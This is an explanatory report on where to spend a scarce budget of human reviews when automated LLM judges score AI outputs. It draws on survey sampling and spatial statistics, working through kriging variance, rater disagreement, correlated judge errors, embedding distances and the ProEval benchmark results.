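# Where to spend scarce human review when automated graders disagree: adaptive sampling and data fusion for AI evaluation

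## Many outputs, cheap graders and few human reviews

Developers evaluate an AI system by collecting its outputs, such as a chatbot's answers to users, and checking how many are correct, helpful or safe. Human judgment is the usual reference for these grades. Because people are slow and expensive, many teams also use automated graders, which are programs or models that score an output immediately and for very little money. A large language model (LLM) used this way is called an LLM judge. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts its price at one cent or less per evaluation. Expert review can cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites labelling by cancer specialists at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours.

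A team can score every output with automated graders but have people carefully check only a few. It has to decide which outputs people should review and how to use their grades. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a budget problem with a cheap "weak rater" and an expensive "strong rater". Similar problems arise in two older fields. Survey sampling estimates facts about a population from a random sample, and spatial statistics predicts quantities such as air pollution in places where they haven't been measured.

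This report uses one invented example throughout. A team has a pool of 10,000 chatbot answers, five from each of 2,000 conversations. Two LLM judges, A and B, score every answer from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). Judge C reads whole conversations and gives each a single score. Each score costs one cent, so the three judges cost $220 in total. The team can also afford 200 human reviews, enough to cover 2% of the pool. In each review, one person reads one answer and marks it acceptable (1) or not (0).

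Relying on automated graders alone is sometimes defensible. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts LLM ratings as a substitute for human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined, but argues that expert ratings remain the standard in areas such as safety assessment and mental health.

### Four targets

Which 200 answers to review depends on what the team wants to learn. The simplest quantity to estimate is the pool average, which is the share of the 10,000 answers that people would accept. A random sample works for this because every answer has a known chance of selection. The team can improve on equal chances by favouring answers on which the judges are likely to be wrong, as long as every answer keeps some chance of selection. It can then use prediction-powered inference to combine the reviews with the automated scores. This method corrects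 the judges' average using the errors found in the random sample.

A developer who wants to repair the chatbot needs a map of its failures instead. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one input the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. Suppose the chatbot gets questions about drug doses wrong, and these make up 1% of the pool. A random sample of 200 requests would contain about two of them, too few to show a pattern. A better plan for mapping is to review twenty of these questions and spread the remaining reviews so that every large group of requests gets at least one. *Introduction to sampling for mapping* explains that mapping doesn't strictly require random selection, because a statistical model of the variation can be used to estimate the uncertainty.

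But the same 200 reviews would give a poor estimate of the average, and using a model does not automatically correct it. In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus simulated a field of values around 10 and sampled it mostly where the values were high. He then filled in the rest by kriging, which predicts an unmeasured value from measured neighbours. The predictions were 0.482 too high on average. Kriging is unbiased over all the fields that its model could generate, but its predictions for a single field can still be biased if the sample is lopsided.

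The third target is a ranking of systems. Suppose the 2,000 conversations are 1,000 pairs, in which an old and a new version of the chatbot received the same scripted requests. Where both versions gave the same advice, a reviewer's verdict changes both averages equally and doesn't help show which version is better. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a selection rule based on this observation. At each step, the rule picks the request on which the candidate models' answers differ most, giving more weight to models that still have a good chance of being the best. It beat the strongest alternative on all 23 datasets and needed up to 81.8% fewer annotations to find the best model. The paper's annotations are reference answers rather than human grades, but the same reasoning applies to the chatbot example.

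Finally, the team may want to know how reliable a grader is, for instance whether judge A can work next month without supervision. Unell and colleagues draw 20 random candidate sets, each with as many outputs as people can review, and compute how well the judge agrees with other LLM judges on each set. People then review the set on which this agreement is closest to its value over the whole pool. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random set. They assume that a set with typical agreement between models also has typical agreement between a model and people.

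A grader's reliability also depends on how it is used. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels over 5,000 prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and using the judge to pick the best of four answers captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would bring. To test whether judge A can choose between two answers to the same request, the team needs to review both answers. A sample of 200 answers to 200 different requests would contain no such pair.

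Spatial statisticians face the same conflict. According to *On Information About Covariance Parameters in Gaussian Matérn Random Fields* (2022), evenly spread sites are best for predicting a field, but many sites must be close together to learn how quickly its values change with distance. Some designs combine both layouts as a compromise.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Imagine the team repeating its whole procedure many times, with a fresh draw of 200 answers each time. The bias of its estimate is the gap between the average result over these repetitions and the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, contains both:

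mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose people would accept 80% of the 10,000 answers. The accepted share in a random sample of 200 is an unbiased estimate with a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.0008, or a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. Averaging judge A's scores over the whole pool has no sampling variance. But if A is lenient and its average is 86%, the estimate is six points too high every time, with a mean squared error of 0.0036. A judge only two points off would have a mean squared error of 0.0004, half that of the human sample. We can't tell from the scores alone how far off A is.

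Angelopoulos and colleagues require an unbiased estimate of the average and then minimize its variance within the budget. They show that, with human review at a fixed random rate, an automated judge helps only if its mean squared difference from the human grade is below a fraction c_h/(c_h + c_g) of the variance of the human grades, where c_h is the cost of a human grade and c_g that of an automated one. When human grades cost hundreds of times more, the fraction is close to 1. The human grades in the example have a variance of 0.16, so a judge that answers only 0 or 1 has to disagree with people on fewer than about 16% of answers. Agreement of 83% is therefore too low, and only slightly above the 80% that a judge would reach by passing every answer. The rule applies to an estimator that gives the judge's score full weight before correcting it.

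Unell and colleagues take the opposite view of bias. They argue that when there are very few labels, an unbiased estimate can vary so much that it is almost useless, so it is worth accepting a small bias to reduce the total error.

### What more reviews can and cannot settle

Some uncertainty shrinks as reviews accumulate. The team would know the pool average much more precisely after 2,000 reviews than after 200. Machine-learning researchers call this uncertainty epistemic and contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that this division omits uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce. If all 2,000 conversations are in English, reviewing more of them will not show how the chatbot does in Spanish, but reviewing a few Spanish conversations might.

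People also often disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. The panel of experts in *GrowLoop* (2026) was unanimous on about half of the chatbot responses it rated. One rater may find a brief reply cold while another finds it suitably restrained. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people disagreed about the format of answers and about whether and how a model should refuse a request.

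*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes differences between raters as noise when they come from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, which a team can fix, and as signal when they come from people's beliefs and experience. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, add that the form itself has an effect, because a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still tick one. They suggest letting raters tick every option they consider reasonable. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that the causes are hard to separate in practice.

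If half of all competent reviewers would accept an answer, one review of it is a coin toss, and a second reviewer would contradict the first half the time. A hundred reviews would estimate the share of acceptance to within about five points, and *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) collected 100 labels per example to estimate such shares. But even a hundred reviews would not produce a verdict, because people don't agree on one. The problem is worst when a team sends people the cases on which the automated graders look doubtful. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between models and a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people, even in the studies whose human coders were more consistent.

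If the team defines the pool average as the average share of people who would accept an answer, one review per answer by a randomly chosen person gives an unbiased estimate. Reviewing 200 answers once each gives a smaller variance than reviewing 100 answers twice each, because the additional answers also average out the differences between answers. Single reviews can mislead if the team instead wants the share of answers that a majority would accept. If 60% of people would accept each answer, single reviews would average 60%, but a majority would accept every answer, so the correct figure would be 100%. The choice between more items and more ratings also depends on the measure when teams compare systems. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more ratings per item helped one measure of performance and more items helped another.

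### Errors that come together

Reviewers also have consistent habits, so a strict reviewer is strict on every answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons of two models from 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when it tracked each rater across conversations.

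The general arithmetic is short. Let n graders score the same output, each with an error of variance τ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is nτ² from the errors singly plus n(n−1)ρτ² from the pairs. Division by n² gives the variance of their average:

τ²[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

Independent errors would give τ²/n. The effective number, meaning how many independent graders would do as well, is therefore

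n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

and however many graders the team adds, it never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges from seven model families, on a task with 100 human labels per item. The effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a ceiling near 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A bank of ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower mean correlation, 0.206, and was worth 3.51. Asking one model again and again yields less still: ten repeated ratings amounted to between one and two independent ones in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025).

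These figures measure only the spread of errors, not bias that the graders share. If all the graders are lenient by six points, their average is too. The effective number also converts directly into the variance of a raw average only when the graders' errors have equal variances, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains.

Brus criticises a common misuse of the formula, in which statisticians treat a random sample as smaller than it is because neighbouring places resemble each other. This is a mistake when estimating the mean of a fixed population, because the randomness comes from the draw. The five answers in a conversation may well resemble each other, but 200 answers drawn at random from the pool still count as 200. Drawing 40 whole conversations would be different, because each draw would bring in five similar answers at once.

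### Why spatial statistics is relevant

Spatial statistics grew out of mining, where Danie Krige in the 1950s improved estimates of ore grades by using the similarity of neighbouring samples. Spatial statisticians have since had decades of practice combining data from good and bad instruments. *A Simple and Robust Multi-Fidelity Data Fusion Method* (2025) combines four official air-quality stations in Germany with 40 cheap, citizen-run sensors. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating mobile and fixed monitoring data for high-resolution PM2.5 mapping*, combined 52 fixed stations with 320 sensors on taxis, and their maps differed from the stations by 4.35% and from the raw taxi readings by 31.77%. Other sources are coarse rather than noisy. Fuentes and Patterson (2026), in *From Kriging to Spatial AI*, describe a method that fuses sparse monitors with the output of an atmospheric model,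 which covers every grid cell but has its own biases. The method estimates one underlying pollution field together with the errors of both sources, so it treats neither source as the truth. In statistics, a measurement's support is the area or unit it refers to, and *A Bayesian Multisource Fusion Model for Spatiotemporal PM2.5 in an Urban Setting* (2025) calls combining point monitors with gridded data the classic change-of-support problem.

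In the chatbot example, the human reviews correspond to the official stations, judges A and B to the cheap sensors, and judge C to the coarse grid. Once the team has the variances and correlations, the same formulas apply to boreholes and chatbot answers.

Other parts of the analogy with air pollution need evidence. The pollution in a grid cell is by definition the average over its points, but a conversation's score need not be the average of its five answers' scores, since one dangerous answer can make the whole conversation unacceptable. Air also has a single pollutant concentration at a given place and time, while an answer that divides people has no single correct grade. The most important difference is that outputs have no natural coordinates. Monitoring stations do, and nearby stations tend to have similar readings because air mixes. For chatbot answers, the team has to choose a measure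 of distance, based on topic or wording for example, and then check on reviewed answers that people give similar grades to answers that are close together. The check is needed because two answers about the same drug can differ by a single digit in the dose that makes one of them unsafe.

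## How kriging predicts ungraded cases and states its uncertainty

If the team's distance between answers passes this check, kriging can use the 200 reviewed answers to predict how people would grade the other 9,800, with a variance for each prediction. The mathematician Georges Matheron turned Krige's work on ore grades into a general theory in the 1960s, and *A tutorial guide to geostatistics* dates the name "kriging", chosen in Krige's honour, to the same period. Machine-learning researchers call the same equations Gaussian process regression.

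### How grades vary with distance

A kriging model treats the quality of each answer as a random quantity that tends to be similar for similar answers. The usual model is a Gaussian process. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on the subject, defines this as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Two functions specify it completely. The mean function gives the expected quality of each answer, and the covariance function gives the covariance between the qualities of any two answers. A common choice for the covariance at distance h is the exponential:

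C(h) = σ² exp(−h/a)

Here σ² is the variance of quality, and a larger a means that the similarity between answers fades more slowly with distance.

Spatial statisticians usually estimate the covariance from a variogram. For each distance h, they take all pairs of measurements about that far apart and compute half the average squared difference, γ(h). With pass-or-fail grades, the squared difference is 1 if the two grades differ and 0 if they agree, so γ(h) is half the share of pairs with different grades. If people accept 80% of answers, two unrelated answers get different grades with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the variogram levels off at 0.16 for large distances. This level is called the sill, and the distance at which the curve reaches it is called the range. If a curve only approaches the sill, the range is by convention the distance at which it gets 95% of the way there.

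Now suppose that nearly identical answers still get different grades 12% of the time. The curve then starts at 0.06 instead of 0, and this jump is called the nugget. *Kriging Interpolation*, a guide from the University Consortium for Geographic Information Science (UCGIS), explains that practitioners fit a model to the variogram and subtract it from the sill to get the covariance. In this example, nearly identical answers have a covariance of 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

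A large nugget limits how well neighbouring cases can predict an ungraded one. Burgess (2019) mapped the sodium content of soil at a site in Wales and got an intricate map with a fairly large estimation variance, which the study attributes to a large nugget. Fuentes and Patterson point out that a nugget can have two causes. If it comes from measurement error, the prediction for a place already measured should be smoother than the measurement. If it comes from real differences over very short distances, predictions for new places should keep that variation. For the chatbot, reviewers' lapses are measurement error, while a single wrong digit in a dose is a real difference. The team can separate the two by having different people review the same answer, because differences between answers can't cause those grades to disagree.

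### The kriging equations

Let y be the list of reviewed grades and μ their expected value. For an ungraded answer, the equations are:

prediction = μ + c₀ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

prediction variance = σ² − c₀ᵀ Σ⁻¹ c₀

The list c₀ contains the covariance between the ungraded answer's quality and each reviewed grade. Σ is the table of covariances among the reviewed grades, with the variance of the review noise, τ², added along its diagonal. Multiplying c₀ by the inverse of Σ turns the covariances into weights, with less weight on grades that are noisy or that largely repeat each other. No other weighted sum of the grades has a smaller mean squared error under the model. In the variance, σ² is the uncertainty before any review, and the subtracted term is the amount by which the reviews reduce it.

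This version, simple kriging, assumes the mean is known. Ordinary kriging allows for an unknown constant mean by making the weights add up to one, and universal kriging lets the mean depend on known features, such as an answer's length. The number of arithmetic steps in the heaviest computation grows with the cube of the number of reviews, but is only about 1.3 million for 200 reviews.

The inputs don't have to be places on a map. *Regression* reports a test of predicting the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 numbers describing the arm's position and movement. Gaussian process regression had a mean squared error of 1.1% of the variance, against 7.5% for linear regression. But the test had 44,484 training examples available, far more than the team's 200 reviews.

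A case with one neighbour shows how the equations work. Measure quality on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose people have reviewed one answer whose quality has a correlation of 0.8 with that of the ungraded answer, and that the review noise has a variance of 0.25. Then:

weight = 0.8 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.64

prediction variance = 1 − 0.8² / (1 + 0.25) = 0.488

If the neighbour's grade is one unit above the mean, the prediction is 0.64 above it. The single review removes about half of the uncertainty. With a noise variance of 1, the weight falls to 0.4 and the prediction variance rises to 0.68. Even a noiseless review would leave a variance of 0.36, because the two answers are not identical.

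These variances refer to the underlying quality. The variance for predicting a reviewer's actual grade also includes the noise variance, so it is 0.488 + 0.25 = 0.738.

If a second reviewed neighbour also has a correlation of 0.8 with the ungraded answer and a noise variance of 0.25, each neighbour gets a weight of 0.8 / (1.25 + r), where r is the correlation between the two neighbours' qualities. The prediction variance is 1 − 1.28 / (1.25 + r). Two near-duplicates with r = 0.95 get weights of 0.36 each. Their combined weight is only slightly more than the single neighbour's, and the variance falls only from 0.488 to 0.418. If the ungraded answer instead lies midway between its neighbours on a line, the exponential covariance gives r = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The weights are then 0.42 each and the variance is 0.323, so the second review reduces the variance more than twice as much as it does when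 the neighbours are near-duplicates.

A near neighbour can also make a distant one useless. For example, the second answer might lie behind the first on the line, with a correlation of 0.8 with the first and 0.64 with the ungraded answer. If the reviews are noiseless, the exponential model gives the second answer a weight of exactly zero. Statisticians call this effect screening. With a noise variance of 0.25, the second answer gets a weight of 0.17 and the first gets 0.53, because the distant review now helps to average out the noise in the near one.

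### Why the variance does not depend on the grades

The grades y appear in the equation for the prediction but not in the one for its variance. With fixed covariance parameters and Gaussian errors, the variance depends on which answers people review and how noisy their reviews are.

The team can calculate the variances of 0.418 and 0.323 before anyone has read an answer. It can compare entire batches of 200 in the same way, then send the best batch to several reviewers at once. If the only aim is to reduce the prediction variance, the team need not wait for the first grades before choosing the remaining cases, because no grade could change the plan.

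The drawback is that a surprising grade doesn't raise the stated uncertainty around it. In the case with one neighbour, a grade three units below the mean moves the prediction to −1.92, but the variance is still 0.488, the same as after an average grade. Similarly, if one of the two near-duplicates gets +2 and the other −2, the prediction is 0 with a variance of 0.418, the same as if both had received 0. Under the model, the difference between these two grades has a standard deviation of only 0.77, so a gap of 4 should almost never occur. Such a gap suggests that the model is wrong in this part of the pool, perhaps because the two answers differ in a detail that the distance measure misses.

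Some geostatisticians therefore prefer the interpolation variance, which depends on the neighbours' values. It is the weighted average of the squared differences between those values and the prediction. With weights of one half each, it is 4 for the contradictory pair and 0 for the pair that agrees. Da Rocha and Yamamoto (2000), in *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, tested both measures at a Brazilian iron mine. They left out each of 6,884 drillholes in turn and predicted its ore grade from its neighbours. The widths of the intervals derived from the kriging variance did not correlate with the actual errors, while the widths of those derived from the interpolation variance correlated reasonably well.

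The test was hard for kriging because the holes lay on a regular grid. Nearly every hole had the same arrangement of neighbours, so the kriging standard deviations fell into only three to five classes and could hardly correlate with anything. Where some areas have many more samples than others, the kriging variance would distinguish between them. The interpolation variance also has a weakness, because it is zero whenever the neighbours agree, even if they are all far away.

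Goovaerts (1998), in *Pierre Goovaerts on Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, doubts that the kriging variance is much use even for choosing new samples, because it mostly leads people to sample where they have few samples already: "You don't need geostat for that!" The objection is fair for sites on a map, where anyone can see the gaps, but gaps among 10,000 chatbot answers are harder to see. The kriging variance also accounts for noise and redundancy.

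### Error, confidence and disagreement

The prediction variance is the average squared error that the model implies for answers in a given position. The actual error is the gap between the prediction and the truth for one particular answer. The team can learn it only by reviewing that answer, and it may be close to zero even where the variance is high.

Kriging's uncertainty is also different from a grader's confidence. Judge A may output a confidence of 99% for a score, but the kriging equations don't use this figure unless the team finds a way to convert it into a noise variance.

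The prediction variance depends on how closely an answer resembles human-reviewed ones, not on how much the graders disagree. If judges A and B both score an answer 0.9, their spread is zero, but a kriging model built on the human reviews still gives the answer its full prior variance of 1 when no reviewed answer lies within the model's correlation range. If the judges give 0.2 and 0.9 to an answer that closely resembles a dozen reviewed ones, the spread is large but the prediction variance is small.

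Goovaerts describes a check on whether the stated variances match the actual errors. The team leaves out each reviewed answer in turn, predicts its grade from the others and divides the squared error by the stated variance. The average of these ratios should be close to 1. When reviews are noisy, the correct divisor is the variance for a new grade (0.738 in the worked case) rather than the variance for the underlying quality (0.488).

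The variances can pass this check and still be wrong for individual answers. Suppose the stated variance is 1 everywhere, but the true variance is 0.5 for half the pool and 1.5 for the other half. The average ratio is still 1. The team can guard against this by calculating the average ratio separately for each large group of answers.

### The same covariance everywhere

Kriging usually assumes stationarity, which in its common form means that the mean is constant and the covariance between two points depends only on their separation. Many models also assume isotropy, which means that the direction of the separation doesn't matter. Burgess found that the stoniness of land in Wales varied differently in different directions, but the sodium content of the same land did not.

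A pool of chatbot answers is unlikely to be stationary. Suppose people accept 95% of replies to greetings and 50% of answers about drug doses. The variance of the grades is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for greetings and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for dose answers. If the team reviews equal numbers of both and fits a single variance after allowing for the different averages, it gets about 0.15. That is about three times the true variance for greetings and 40% below it for dose answers, so a plan based on it would assign too many reviews to greetings. Fuentes and Patterson warn more generally that a single variogram may average over regions with very different patterns.

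Goovaerts says that equal variance is rare in practice and that people often assume stationarity only because they have too little data to split. One remedy he describes is to rescale the variogram in each neighbourhood so that its sill matches the variance of the nearby data. This changes the stated variances but not the predictions. But with 200 reviews, many neighbourhoods would contain only a handful of grades, so the local variance would be very uncertain. Using a few large groups makes more sense.

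### Gaussian errors and pass-or-fail grades

The human grades in the example are 0 or 1, so their errors can't be Gaussian. Kriging's predictions don't require Gaussian errors, because it needs only means and covariances to find the best weighted sum of the grades. Its variance formula also still gives the correct mean squared error, averaged over all the grades that reviewers might have given. Unlike in the Gaussian case, however, the actual variance depends on which grades they gave. If all ten neighbours of an answer pass, the team should be fairly sure that such answers are acceptable. If five pass and five fail, it should be much less sure of the acceptance rate, but the formula gives the same variance in both cases.

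Gaussian intervals can also include impossible values. A predicted acceptance rate of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 1.15.

The usual solution is to model a hidden score with the Gaussian process and convert it into a probability of acceptance with an S-shaped curve. This makes the calculation harder. The textbook chapter *Gaussian processes* explains that exact inference is possible when observations are exact or have additive Gaussian noise, and it treats other kinds of observation separately. With a hidden score, the uncertainty depends on the grades, so the team can plan a batch only approximately, using its best guess of the acceptance rates. This gives the team a reason to review in several rounds and update the guess each time.

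### Parameters estimated from few reviews

The formulas treat the range, sill and nugget as known, but the team has to estimate them from the same 200 reviews. Estimation is hardest at short distances. A random sample of 200 answers contains 19,900 pairs, but on average only about eight come from the same conversation. If answers in the same conversation are the most similar in the pool, the estimate of the nugget depends largely on those pairs.

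Different parameters can also explain the same data. *Regression* shows this with artificial data from a process with a length-scale (roughly the distance over which values change noticeably) of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the length-scale is set to 0.3, the best-fitting noise is almost zero, so the model treats every small difference as a real change in the curve, and its uncertainty grows rapidly away from the data. If the length-scale is set to 3, the best-fitting noise is 0.89, and the model treats most of the variation as noise. In this example the data were clearly more likely under the true values, but the difference in likelihood may be less clear when few pairs of data points are close together.

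Treating estimated parameters as exact makes kriging's predictions look more certain than they are. Handcock and Stein (1993), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Kriging*, measured this effect with 52 elevations from a hillside. They set aside the elevation where the streams meet, 705 feet, and predicted it. With the best-fitting parameters, the 95% interval was 699 to 707 feet. Averaging over all plausible parameters widened it to 694 to 713 feet and gave the narrower interval only a 73% chance of containing the elevation. Both intervals contain the true value, so this one prediction can't show which is better calibrated. Handcock and Stein conclude that parameter uncertainty often has a large effect on the stated uncertainty and a smaller one on the prediction itself.

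The choice of answers to review matters more when the covariance parameters are unknown. *A Statistical Learning View of Simple Kriging* (2022) compared three layouts of observation points in simulations with a very smooth covariance. When the method used the true covariance, its average error was about the same for all three layouts. When it had to estimate the covariance, the error rose sharply if most of the points lay in a circle.

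The kriging variance also depends indirectly on the grades, because the team uses them to estimate the model's parameters. Refitting the model after a surprising grade may raise the estimated sill or nugget, but this increases the stated uncertainty across the whole pool, not specifically near the surprising case. Sampling suspected failures more heavily distorts the fit further. If half of the reviewed answers fail, their grades have a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.16 in the full pool. *Correcting spatial Gaussian process parameter and prediction variance estimation under informative sampling* (2021) proposes three ways to account for this distortion, each estimating the kriging variance that the team would have obtained from the whole population. A simpler precaution is to choose some of the 200 answers at random, add a few deliberately close pairs, and estimate the parameters from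 these reviews before using the model to choose the rest.

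## What makes two model outputs close to each other

Kriging predicts an answer's grade from the grades of nearby answers, so the team needs a distance measure under which nearby answers get similar grades. Researchers have tried comparing the texts, adjusting that comparison to fit past grades, and using earlier models' scores on the same questions instead of the texts.

### Candidate distances

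A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If v and v′ are the lists for two answers, the distance between the answers is the length of the difference:

d = ‖v − v′‖

Many tools report the cosine of the angle between the lists instead. If every list has length 1, then d² = 2 − 2 × cosine, so both measures rank pairs of answers from closest to farthest in the same order. The team also has to decide whether to embed the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both.

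A tuned embedding passes v through a second, smaller neural network φ, so the distance becomes ‖φ(v) − φ(v′)‖. The team chooses the parameters of φ that make past grades most probable under the kriging model. Differences in the text that went with different grades in the past then increase the distance more.

A score history needs no text. Suppose N earlier models answered the same questions. Let y_ij be the score of model i on question j, and ȳ_j the average score on that question. The covariance between questions j and l is:

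C(j, l) = Σᵢ (y_ij − ȳ_j)(y_il − ȳ_l) / (N − 1)

Kriging can use this covariance directly. If four models score 1, 1, 0, 0 on both an arithmetic question and a French history question, the two questions have a covariance of 1/3, the highest possible with four models, despite their different topics. A third question with scores 0, 0, 1, 1 has a covariance of −1/3 with both, so a model that gets it right is more likely to get the other two wrong.

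Score histories have two limitations. They describe questions rather than answers, so two different answers to the same question are at distance zero. And if every earlier model passed a question, the variance of its scores is zero. Kriging then predicts with no uncertainty that the new chatbot will pass too, and a sampling plan that reduces variance never selects the question. The method will therefore miss any failure that an update introduces on such a question.

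The method also needs earlier models that answered the same questions, which is realistic for scripted requests but not for live conversations. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes this requirement by comparing models through embeddings of their past responses, which can be to different questions.

### One digit apart

Two long answers about paracetamol might differ only in the adult limit. One correctly gives it as 4 g in 24 hours, and the other gives it as 14 g, which could kill someone. An embedding summarises the whole text as a list of numbers, so the two answers will have almost the same embedding.

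In the variogram example above, people accepted 80% of answers, the grades had a variance of 0.16, and nearly identical answers had a covariance of 0.10. If a reviewer accepts the 4 g answer, kriging predicts this acceptance rate for the other one:

0.8 + (0.10 / 0.16) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.925

The nugget allows some near-identical answers to get different grades, but it can't identify which ones. Tuning the embedding could help if the past grades include enough pairs like this. A score history can't help, because both answers respond to the same question. A judge that checks doses would give the two answers different scores, and the team can let the kriging mean depend on those scores.

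Treating similar outputs as unrelated does less harm than treating different outputs as similar. If two correct answers use very different words, kriging treats them as unrelated and the team may review both, which wastes a review but doesn't create false confidence.

### Quality, grader error and disagreement

The two paracetamol answers also show that a pool has several surfaces, which can vary at different scales. Let quality, q, be the share of competent reviewers who would accept an answer. It falls from nearly 1 for the first answer to nearly 0 for the second. Human disagreement, measured as the variance of a single review, is q(1 − q), which is close to zero for both because almost everyone accepts the first and rejects the second. Judge A's error is its score minus q. If A overlooks the digit, its error jumps from about 0 to about 1. If A instead scores all long answers 0.1 too high,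 its error is the same for both answers and for thousands of others.

Scales can differ considerably on real maps. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026), the labels for old-growth forest had a range of 6.6 to 6.7 km, while elevation, one of the variables used to predict them, had a range of 16.4 to 21.2 km.

The team shouldn't estimate the range for human grades from judge A's scores, even though it has 10,000 of those and only 200 reviews. A's scores are the sum of quality and A's error, so if the error is broad and smooth, the scores will make quality look smoother than it is. A later section discusses whether such errors cluster.

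### ProEval

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, provides the most detailed comparison of these distances. It estimates how often a model fails on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, after scoring only a few of them. Failure counts as 1 and success as 0. Huang and colleagues tested 16 language models on nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 questions each. Five of the datasets cover mathematics, law, reasoning and questions about images. In the other four, the model judges whether content is safe and fails when it disagrees with human labels. Each estimate could use 1% of a dataset, or 7 to 20 questions.

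The system learns a Gaussian process from earlier models' scores and then treats the average failure rate as an integral over the distribution of questions. Estimating an integral this way is called Bayesian quadrature. For a fixed set of M questions, the integral is just the average of the kriging predictions:

estimate = (1/M) Σⱼ μ(xⱼ)

variance of the estimate = (1/M²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

Here μ is the prediction for a question given the scores so far, and k is the remaining covariance between two questions. At each step, the system scores the question that would most reduce the remaining variance.

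The table gives the mean absolute error for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a fraction of 1. The last column averages the published figures over all nine datasets. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and GQA of questions about images.

| Estimate | Choice of questions | StrategyQA | GQA | Nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample average | random | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
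| Score history | random | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Score history | reduces variance | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Tuned embeddings | random | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.056 |
| Tuned embeddings | reduces variance | 0.022 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| Raw embeddings | random | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| Raw embeddings | reduces variance | 0.128 | 0.177 | 0.106 |

Score histories cut the average error from 0.067 to 0.015. Most of the gain came from the prior, which lowered the error to 0.027 even with randomly chosen questions, and active selection supplied about a fifth. On StrategyQA, the drop from 0.015 to 0.011 is too small to interpret because each active-selection figure comes from a single run.

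Much of the prior's value may come from the average of the earlier models' scores rather than from the covariance. Huang and colleagues report that the score-history version often came within one percentage point of the truth after one or two questions. One or two scores provide little information about 1,500 questions, so the average must have been nearly right from the start.

Raw embeddings did worse than plain random sampling on seven of the nine datasets. For both kinds of embedding, choosing questions to reduce the variance also gave a larger average error than choosing them at random. This is probably because the variance formula relies on the covariance, so a misleading distance also directs reviews to the wrong questions.

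But Gemini 2.5 Flash was an unusually bad case for embeddings. The paper's tables for all 16 models contain 140 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing questions actively gave a smaller error than random sampling in 94 of them with raw embeddings and in 116 with score histories. A method no better than random sampling would be expected to do so in about 80, because a few large errors pull up the average error of random sampling, and a single random sample therefore beats that average about 57% of the time. By that standard, embeddings helped a little and score histories helped a lot. The embedding version also took its prior mean from other models' scores here, so this was not a test of embeddings alone.

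When no model had answered the benchmark before, the system had to rely on embeddings and a constant prior mean of 0.5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat random sampling on six of nine datasets, but its average error was slightly higher, at 0.071 compared with 0.067. Its error on GQA was 0.016, compared with 0.177 in the main test with the same embeddings. A difference this large suggests that a single run is weak evidence about performance on any one dataset.

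Huang and colleagues also tried four embedding models on StrategyQA, with 50 questions each. The errors ranged from 0.043 to 0.090, and models with longer embedding vectors generally did better. But Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about 17% of StrategyQA questions drawn at random, so a plain random sample of 50 would have an average error of about 0.043, which the best embedding model only matched.

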